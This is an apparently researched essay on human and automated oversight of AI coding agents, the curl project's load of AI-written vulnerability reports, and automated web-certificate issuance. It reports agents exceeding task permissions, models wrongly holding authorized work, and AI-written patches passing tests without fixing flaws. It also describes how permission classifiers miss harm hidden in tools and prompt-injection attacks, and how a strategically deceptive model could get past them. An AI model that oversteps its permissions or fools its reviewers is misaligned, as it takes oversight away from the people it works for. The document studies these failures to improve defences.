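Anthropic's later tests gave somewhat better results. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo retested it on both those and the attacks it had withheld. Misses across the two sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and newly missed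 about 2% of those it had caught. If it had also missed 12% of the withheld attacks at first, it would now miss just under 8%, so most of the improvement would have carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Serious unrequested harm was also less common in flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), but this is weaker evidence for the classifier because users chose their own mode.

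Anthropic also commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference mostly reflects the agents rather than the reviewers. With every permission check off, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19% succeeded, and the sandbox and reviewer together reduced that rate by about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

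Outside researchers have misled automated reviewers of this kind into approving harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues report similar failures in OpenAI's own tests and say users shouldn't treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. They also say Auto-review offers no protection against a model that is strategically hiding its intent, since the model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

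### Independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable result for auto mode, which missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the task permitted (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for maintaining software and servers. Each prompt states the user's goal clearly but leaves unclear the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared each one with what the task permitted.

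Part of this failure comes from the second tier, edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never examines. These edits made up 36.8% of all the changes. On clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 93% of the excessive actions, agents that couldn't find the expected command often edited the files that record a system's state instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because the programmer can undo them, but that reasoning fails when another system acts on the edited file before anyone looks at it.

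Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it blocked only 29.7% of the excessive ones (missing 70.3%) and 31.9% of the acceptable ones. On these tasks, its decisions were therefore essentially no help in distinguishing excessive actions from acceptable ones. Making the classifier stricter or more lenient would change how many actions it blocks without improving its ability to tell the two groups apart.

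Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, and they are right. A miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the dangerous actions it is tested on. Somebody had recognized Anthropic's 52 actions as wrong, while AmPermBench consists entirely of borderline cases. Its 81% also counts actions that never reached the classifier. The miss rate in ordinary use depends on how often real instructions are as vague as AmPermBench's, so neither number measures it. The instruction "Clean up old branches" suggests that at least some are that vague.

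The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's improvements, but two later studies also found large gaps. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead an agent to cause a specific harm, such as leaking a password. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all.

They then built 102 tasks in which the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. For example, an agent might run `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files but here also deletes the source code. Auto mode reduced the harm rate only from 71.6% to 62.7%. Each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of those. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart, however capable it is.

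Wu, Chen and colleagues' alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, and keeps or reverses the changes based on the model's answer. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, with the same working agent and reviewing model, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of their harmless counterparts. A typical review took about three seconds.

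This is strong evidence that the reviewer's problem was a lack of information rather than a lack of strictness. It is weaker evidence about auto mode as people use it, because the experiment replaced both Anthropic's agent and its classifier model with other companies' models. Like YoloFS, Caper can't undo a sent email, and a program can behave well during the trial run and cause harm later.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested which unnecessary actions five defenses would let an agent take, even if the agent usually wouldn't take them. For 97 everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment, they generated tool calls that the task didn't need and recorded which ones each defense would allow. They weighted the calls by potential harm, so an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at a calendar. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted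 total, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four defenses in their standard setups. A plain list of the tools each task needs, with no limit on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%.

Auto mode was also the least obstructive, refusing at most 2.5% of the calls that a task was entitled to make, while the others refused between 5% and 40% of them. Anthropic evidently accepted more open permissions in exchange for fewer interruptions. The test may exaggerate the danger for programmers, because the tasks involved banking, messages and travel instead of code, and an unnecessary call does no harm if the agent never makes it. But it does show which calls an agent could still make if it went wrong.

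Codex has had less outside scrutiny of this kind. Wu, Chen and colleagues left it out of their tests because its reviewer examines only requests to act outside the project folder, and most of the harms in those tests happen inside the folder.

### Why consent is harder to recognize than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger that the agent would delete something or overwrite a shared history of the code, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which replaces the shared version of the work. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

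A reviewer can often recognize danger from the action alone, since deleting a shared database is risky whoever requests it. But whether the user consented depends on what they said earlier, which is usually a few words about a goal and may not settle the question. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent finds three jobs with similar names, nothing in the transcript shows which one the user meant. Even a better model could only recognize that the information is missing and ask the user, which takes up the attention that the automated reviewer was supposed to save.

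More specific instructions make the reviewer's job easier. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it. Because the user had said "read-only", the reviewer had a stated limit to compare with the action. As agents work for longer on one instruction, though, the reviewer has to judge more actions against the same few words.

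Models also sometimes fail to recognize consent when the evidence for it is good. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) gave models 106 written scenarios, each ending just before an agent acts, and asked whether the agent should proceed or hold for review. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe actions but wrongly held 28.1% of the authorized ones.

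In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people, although a legal review has found the calculation unlawful. All 30 combinations held the action. In a matching scenario, the agent is about to send a single debt notice, with signed confirmation that the law permits it, the records support it and the recipient has had due process. Of the 30 combinations, 24 still held the action. The models seem to have reacted more to the resemblance to a known scandal than to the evidence. More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. One small Google model got 93% of its answers right with minimal reasoning and 83% with a high setting.

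The result looks like the reverse of AmPermBench's, where the classifier let most excessive actions through, but SteerBench-Work supplies documents that settle the limits of permission, which AmPermBench leaves vague. The difficult part of both tests is working out what someone has authorized. SteerBench-Work tests general models on written descriptions, not the reviewers in Codex or Claude Code, so its percentages don't apply to those products.

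People find these cases difficult too. The majority label from three human raters matched the benchmark's label 87.7% of the time. When the raters' labels are used instead, the models held even more of the authorized work (41.1%), but the scenarios that resembled famous incidents were only slightly harder than the incidents themselves.

Anthropic's auto mode now has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This works for actions that are nearly always wrong, but it wouldn't work for deletion, which is a normal part of programming.

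### A million requests a day

Suppose an organization's agents send a million requests a day to an automated reviewer, and one in 10,000, or 100 a day, is dangerous. At the 11% miss rate from the tester study, 11 dangerous requests would get through every day. At Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate, the reviewer would also stop about 4,000 harmless requests. Checking those by hand at one minute each would take about 67 hours, which is more than eight people can do in an eight-hour day. The share of dangerous requests is invented, and the two error rates come from different tests, so the example shows only the scale of the problem.

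The number of misses follows directly from the volume:

expected misses = requests × share that is dangerous × miss rate

At ten million requests a day, the same reviewer lets through 110 dangerous actions. Its miss rate would have to fall to 1.1% to keep that number at 11. Anthropic's work with Apollo cut misses by less than half, while tool calls from ChatGPT users through MCP grew 98-fold between January and August. An automated reviewer can keep up with the number of decisions, but the harm still grows unless the reviewer improves, or agents become safer, as fast as volume rises.

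Individual users would hardly notice the misses. A programmer whose agent makes 100 reviewed requests a day would take about 630 days to reach an even chance of a miss. The organization has 11 misses a day, though nearly everyone in it has had none.

Making the reviewer stricter would create much more work for the people who check blocked requests. Anthropic's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full system, but it stopped 8.5% of harmless requests. In the example, using only the first stage would catch about ten more dangerous requests a day and stop about 81,000 more harmless ones. Checking those by hand would take roughly 130 hours for each additional dangerous request caught.

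If people reviewed every stopped request, they might approve some of the dangerous ones. Only one in 46 would be dangerous, and people are poor at finding rare targets. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that auto mode had blocked. If tired reviewers overruled the classifier at that rate, they would release 76 of the 89 dangerous requests it had blocked. They would probably do better, since a warning that the classifier had blocked the request should make them more careful. Still, the risk is a good reason to return most denials to the agent.

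Codex and Claude Code both use automated reviewers, which reduce the number of actions people have to review. If the rates in OpenAI's snapshot held for a million actions of all kinds, 72,000 would go to the reviewer and 300 to a person, who would need about five hours to review them at a minute each.

### The work that stays with people

People still have to decide what the reviewer should enforce. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, but an organization can add other repositories, storage and internal services. In Codex, an organization can adjust the sandbox and write its own review policy. OpenAI advises users who face too many routine reviews to first change what the agent can do without review, for example by allowing one exact test command, instead of making the reviewer approve more. A mistake in such a rule affects every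 later action it covers, so writing these rules deserves more care than answering any single approval prompt.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. People also have to investigate what went wrong after an action has run. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security team that receives alerts about unusual behavior by Codex. An AI agent first reads the logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and the team then reviews its analysis. The team's oversight therefore depends largely on what that agent reports.

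Managing agents is a growing part of work at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. According to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the report found that 22% of interactive Claude sessions were devoted to meta-work, up from 10%.

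That is a share of sessions, not of working hours, so it doesn't show that employees spend a fifth of their time supervising. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, dates the increase to a six-month period and counts writing standing instructions as well as checking output, so some of the work isn't oversight in the strict sense. Even so, the share more than doubled at a company that already uses auto mode by default for its own programming, so automating approvals evidently didn't end the need for people to manage agents.

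*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects the report to 1980s research on safety-critical systems, which found that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Hochstein points out that the report does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The report describes human attention as the bottleneck partly because agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. Neely objects that this measure counts someone going home for the night as a delay. Leaving an agent waiting until morning for a decision about a production database may do the business little harm.

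## Code and bug reports that arrive faster than people can review them

A programmer who tires of Claude Code's approval prompts can narrow the task, change the settings or stop the agent. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what goes into its code, have no such control over strangers' agents that send them requests. Most of these requests are proposed code changes, called pull requests, or reports of security vulnerabilities. The senders can submit more without waiting for an answer, so the queue can keep growing.

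### Why judging costs more than sending

Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a data transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. His *The pressure* (2026) describes how he handles a vulnerability report. He verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch to fix the flaw, works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory, and discusses all of this with the reporter and the security team. According to his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), this takes hours to days per report.

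The slides also note that better reports take longer to review. Early AI-written reports often described functions that didn't exist, so a maintainer could reject them once that was clear. Current reports usually describe something real, so a maintainer has to understand the problem well enough to decide whether it endangers anyone.

Pull requests are hard to judge for a similar reason. An agent can run the tests and stop when they pass, but the maintainer also has to consider what the tests leave out. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious vulnerabilities. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach the flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. A reviewer would have to understand the original flaw to notice these problems.

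When reports are cheaper to produce, it also becomes worthwhile to send ones that are less likely to be right. Suppose a project pays $500 for each confirmed vulnerability (all the numbers here are invented). If a report takes $250 of labor to produce, a reporter needs half of the reports to be right to break even. If an AI tool produces one for $1, one in 500 is enough. At that rate, maintainers who take three hours to review each report would spend 1,500 hours for each real vulnerability, and the reporter would pay for none of that time.

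### More code, and often no second reader

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) collects figures on how fast agents are adding to the code that people have to review. One developer using an agent sent as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request. In 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor, the number of lines added rose 281% in the first month, but the gain faded after two months.

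Many teams accept agents' code without a second person's review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent pull requests that public projects merged (accepted into their code) between May 7 and June 5, 2026. No human reviewer took part in 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code. Projects merged half of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within 11 minutes.

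The sample is small, and Amplifying counts only people other than the author who reviewed the change on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. If a programmer read every line of their own agent's work before merging it, the work would still count as unreviewed. A recorded review also doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code carefully. Tony Garcia, the security chief of a financial technology company, told TechTarget in *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that his agents can produce dozens of pull requests a day, and that this eventually leads people to rubber-stamp them.

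### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes the results in a dashboard and ledger (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

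It had nevertheless reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. That is more than three times the 1,596 that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted from the same page in May. The outside firms did not check most of the 5,087 before they went to maintainers.

Few of the reported flaws have a recorded fix. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, analyzed the ledger and counted 217 findings marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares this with the 629 flaws counted as patched on Anthropic's dashboard and says the larger number includes fixes released by maintainers who never replied to the report. The share fixed is about 4% by Garrity's count and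 about 12% by the dashboard's.

Even the 12% figure probably makes maintainers look slower than they are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that well over half of the ledger's entries appeared after September 8, so many projects had had less than two months to respond. VulnCheck also blames delay for a jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670, reasoning that other people find and fix a flaw while the report waits. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is better evidence that the models report the same flaw repeatedly than that maintainers are slow.

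In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. No one at Anthropic reviews the findings first, which removes that delay but leaves the reviewing to the maintainers. Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

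### What happened at curl

Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl's security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities that it confirmed. Many reports were AI-written fabrications, and Stenberg tried several ways to discourage them. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped, but not enough.

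In January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg ended the bounty to remove the incentive to send bad reports, and the project stopped paying on February 1.

The fabrications nearly disappeared that spring, but the number of reports went up. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the rate in April at about double that of 2025, with 15% to 16% of reports describing real vulnerabilities. AI tools had improved, which probably explains the better quality more than the end of the bounty does, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same change. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. In his weekly email of June 5, he said he had apologized to contributors whose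 pull requests he hadn't had time to review.

The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers felt immediate relief and went back to reviewing pull requests and improving the code. No emergency arose, but he couldn't say whether the pause had helped attackers. He had feared an avalanche when reports resumed on August 3, but in an email of August 7 he counted seven in the first week, one of which described a new vulnerability.

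The relief was temporary. In October, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, and a few days later about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's email of October 24. Nearly all the reports concerned minor flaws, but the project couldn't discard them. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalog, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

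Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them or propose a fix. Attackers can read these reports too, so users are exposed for somewhat longer before they get a fix. Stenberg considers this unavoidable and keeps reports of more serious flaws private.

Anthropic had by then found a high-severity flaw in curl, and the project joined OSS Scanner. On November 5, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

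| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these proposed a change that would have created the very vulnerability it described.

The tool correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, close to the 94.2% that outside firms confirmed across Anthropic's other findings. The maintainers judged only 11% of the cases to be vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for that label. The time-consuming part was therefore deciding whether a real problem mattered, and the scanner left most of that work to the maintainers. Stenberg describes the problems as more theoretical than those that users report, since AI tends to find bugs that nobody has run into.

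Another 25 findings arrived in the first week of December, all rated low. In his December 5 email, Stenberg said the team had put them off until after the release planned for December 9. The project still approves every contribution by hand, with AI review tools as an extra check.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has automated more of this work. Its code reviewer examines finished pull requests and leaves comments for the author, whereas Auto-review judges single actions. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI and that, by October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

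Earlier tools mostly checked the changed lines. OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI then made it less likely to comment, accepting that it would miss more faults. Trębacz and colleagues argue that if a tool is noisy, developers will bypass it and it won't catch any faults.

They express the value of a comment as:

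value = *P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Writing *p* for the chance that the comment is correct, *S* for the cost saved, *V* for the cost of checking and *F* for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making when:

*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment from an AI reviewer, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm through distraction and lost trust. If a fault would take an hour to repair later, the reviewer should comment only when the fault is more than 37.5% likely to be real. That threshold drops to about 5% if the repair would take ten hours. A single high threshold would therefore suppress warnings about severe faults that are worth checking even when the warnings are probably wrong. OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance between missed faults and false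 alarms with their own instructions.

When the reviewer comments on a human-written pull request, the author changes the code 53% of the time. For pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version, the figure is 46%. These rates suggest that the comments are often useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI tested for misses using problems that people had already identified, so the test couldn't detect missed faults that everyone else had overlooked too.

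Having few false alarms but more misses is a good tradeoff if a person still reads the code, but a much worse one if the team treats a review without comments as approval. Trębacz and colleagues call that risk serious. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may overlook the same problems as the writer.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Shen and colleagues measured how often AI reviewers accept bad code, using 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based mainly on stronger tests. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort (how much work a model does before answering), for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but couldn't see the stronger tests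 or the official fix.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected: high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at high effort would accept 76 of the 167 wrong ones and reject about 48 of the correct ones. Correct patches would make up 91% of those it accepted, up from 83% before review.

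Asking the same model to review a patch again may not help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict. The sample is small, but it suggests that the misses reflect consistent blind spots more than chance. Opus also accepted wrong patches more often when it appeared to be relying on memory of the official fix (71% versus 46%), although those patches may have been harder.

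The miss rates probably overstate how often the reviewers made real mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stronger test checks, so accepting them may have been reasonable. Only six clearly failed to do what the request asked. The sample also leaves out bad patches that ordinary tests would have caught. The study does provide fairly good evidence that an AI reviewer's approval adds only modest assurance to passing tests. Reviewing a patch cost about 12 cents with Opus and less than a cent with Haiku.

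### What limits on intake cost honest contributors

If automated review can't remove enough of the work, maintainers can restrict what reaches them. Only closing intake is certain to work, because it stops everything. When curl did this in July, people who had found real flaws couldn't report them for a month. Had Anthropic's models found the high-severity flaw then, users would have waited for a fix while anyone with a similar tool could look for the same flaw. The small number of reports in August suggests that few people had been holding one back, but it doesn't show how many gave up.

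Rate limits are milder than bans. In October, curl cut the number of pull requests a contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. A careful contributor with five good fixes now has to wait for reviews before sending the last three. The limit also does little when many people contribute, since 200 people could still have 400 pull requests open. As with bans, people can get around it by opening a second account.

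Requiring bug reporters to demonstrate a flaw used to be a strong filter against bad reports. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) asks for a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script that triggers the flaw. Writing one once took real skill, but in *ignore the slop* (2026) Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". Requiring a reproducer still helps maintainers expose fabricated reports and confirm real ones with less work, but they still have to judge whether the flaw matters. The requirement could also exclude an honest researcher who notices a flaw that is hard to trigger on demand, such as one that depends on rare hardware or precise timing.

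A deposit that the sender loses if the report is bad would restore some of the deterrent that was lost when AI made reports easier to produce. Its fairness would depend on what counts as bad. If curl had kept the deposit for every finding in Anthropic's batch that wasn't a vulnerability, it would have kept 40 of 45, including 36 for real bugs. If it had kept only the deposits for incorrect claims, it would have kept four, and the sender would have had little reason to hold back trivial findings. Any deposit would also be harder for a student to afford than for a company, and maintainers would have to handle the money and settle disputes.

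Requiring a reputation would deal with throwaway accounts, because a new account would start without one. But it would also turn away honest newcomers, and curl has had more of them in 2026 than in any earlier year. In an email of November 21, Stenberg attributes part of the increase to AI tools and part to the public reports, which give people problems to work on. By then, curl had accepted at least ten changes each from five of the year's newcomers. A project could admit newcomers gradually, allowing one open pull request at first and more after good work, but a maintainer would still have to review the first one without knowing anything about its author.

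## Web certificates: automated issuance and the trouble with revocation

Certificate authorities also receive requests from strangers, but software now decides most of them. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that opened to the public in December 2015, had issued over 538 million certificates by January 2019, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt* (2019). No employee reviewed any of them, and the organization behind it had 13 full-time staff. Revoking certificates has been much harder, because it still depends on people acting quickly. An organization that automates approvals for its agents may well also find authority harder to take back than to grant.

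### What the authority used to check

When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, the site sends its certificate. The browser checks that the certificate covers the site's domain name (such as example.com), that it hasn't expired, and that a chain of signatures links it to an authority the browser's maker trusts. If these checks pass and the server proves it has the matching secret key, the browser has confirmed that it reached a server entitled to use that name. This doesn't show who runs the site or whether they are honest.

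Authorities sell three grades of certificate. For domain validation, the authority confirms only that the requester controls the domain name. For organization validation, it also checks the requester's business registration, and extended validation adds more intensive checks. The two higher grades take considerably longer to issue because people must submit and examine documents.

Before Let's Encrypt, even the lowest grade of certificate took money and effort. In 2015, the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one covering a single domain. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate, and about 20% of trusted certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

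The document checks did little for visitors. Aas and colleagues cite research showing that people didn't notice or understand the difference between the grades of certificate, and browsers have since stopped displaying it prominently. Browsers also give every valid certificate for a domain the same powers. So an attacker who tricked a careless authority into issuing the cheapest certificate for a bank's domain could impersonate the bank, however thoroughly another authority had checked the bank's documents.

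### Proof of control without people

Let's Encrypt offers only domain validation, because software can do all of it. Its founders designed a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), which lets a program on the site's server obtain a certificate in six steps:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the authority as its account.
2. It sends an order listing the domain names it wants the certificate to cover.
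3. The authority sends back a random token for each name.
4. The program places the token in a file at a fixed address on the site.
5. The authority fetches the file and checks the token.
6. The program sends the public key for the certificate, and the authority signs the certificate.

A requester can also put a random value in the domain's DNS records, the public directory entries that tell computers where to find a site. Either way, the authority sets a task that only someone who controls the domain should be able to complete. To renew a certificate, the program orders a new one.

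Let's Encrypt's employees can't issue certificates by hand or make exceptions to the rules. Aas and colleagues say this prevents the human errors that led other authorities to issue certificates wrongly. It also keeps costs nearly flat. The organization spent about $3 million in 2018, though it could issue more than a million certificates in a day. In the four years after its launch, the share of pages that Chrome users loaded over HTTPS roughly doubled, to between 72% and 95% depending on their device.

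A flaw in an automated check affects every request that uses the same method. In 2018, the researcher Franz Rosén found that customers of some shared hosting companies could pass one of Let's Encrypt's tests for domains they didn't own. Let's Encrypt disabled the test at once and later replaced it. An attacker who can redirect internet traffic can also fool domain validation, so Let's Encrypt began experimenting with checks from several points on the network at the same time.

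### A narrower question

A fraudster who registers a domain name resembling a bank's can get a certificate without deceiving the certificate authority, because the fraudster does control that name. By 2019, more than half of phishing sites, by some measures, used HTTPS, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse such sites.

Let's Encrypt once checked names against Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous sites, but later stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that an authority sees too little of a site to judge it, because the content can change much faster than authorities issue or revoke certificates. The authority's only penalty would also cut off a whole news site over one malicious advertisement. Browsers can check each page as it loads and warn the visitor about that page alone.

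This argument is convenient for an authority with 13 employees, but it is mostly right. A check at issuance might catch a few obviously fraudulent names, but it would also turn away honest owners and miss any site that became harmful later. Browser makers have instead removed the positive indicator for HTTPS, which some visitors took as approval of a site's content, and now warn about sites that don't use HTTPS.

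Certificate vetting therefore scaled to the whole web by dropping the questions that required judgment and keeping only verification. Certificates for software publishers still name a person or company. Requests from agents can't be vetted this way, because someone still has to judge whether the user wants the action.

### How a browser learns that a certificate is no longer good

An authority may need to revoke a certificate because someone has stolen the secret key or because the authority issued it by mistake. Revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so a browser will accept it until it expires unless the browser has received notice of the revocation. For revocation to work, the owner usually has to request it, the authority has to publish it, and the browser has to check for it.

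The oldest revocation method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file containing the serial numbers of an authority's revoked certificates. Each certificate includes the address of the list the browser should download. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 KB and the largest was 76 MB. Downloading that much to look up one serial number is wasteful, particularly on a phone.

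The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query about a single certificate. The authority's server returns a signed status, usually of less than 1 KB. But the query delays the connection and reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting. Answering these queries also puts a heavy load on the authority. According to daily.dev's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Let's Encrypt's service handled 340 billion queries a month at its peak, which is about 130,000 a second. Even in 2019, most of the roughly 450 signatures its equipment produced each second were for status responses rather than new certificates.

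If a browser refuses to connect when it can't get a certificate's revocation status, a failure at one certificate authority can make all its customers' sites unreachable. Most browsers therefore "soft-fail", meaning they connect as if the certificate were good. This largely defeats the check, because an attacker generally has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and someone who can do that can also block the status query.

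Stapling moves the query to the site's own server, which periodically fetches a signed status and sends it with the certificate. This removes most of the delay and the privacy problem. But an attacker with a stolen key can run a server that omits the status, and a browser that soft-fails will still connect. An owner could close this gap by requesting a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which tells browsers to require the status. Hardly any owners did so, and Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* puts the share among its subscribers at "a very small percentage".

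A browser maker can also send revocations to every browser in advance, so that an attacker has no query to block. Google did this in Chrome with a selected list called CRLSet, but Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 0.35% of revocations. Mozilla's CRLite, built for Firefox, compresses the data to cover far more. In its original design, a compact filter matches every revoked certificate but also a few valid ones. A second filter records those false matches, a third corrects the second, and so on until no errors remain. Mozilla can find these errors because public logs give it a nearly complete set of certificates to test the filters on. The browser then checks each certificate on the user's own machine. WordPress VIP's *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) cites such lists and shorter-lived certificates as reasons for the web host to drop stapling.

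### What owners did after Heartbleed

In April 2014, the discovery of the Heartbleed bug tested the whole process. The bug was in OpenSSL, a software library that many web servers use for encryption. An attacker could send a tiny message while claiming it was up to 64 KB long, and the server would return that much of its memory, which might include its secret key. Since the attack left no record, the owner of any vulnerable server had to assume the key had been stolen. The safe response was to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

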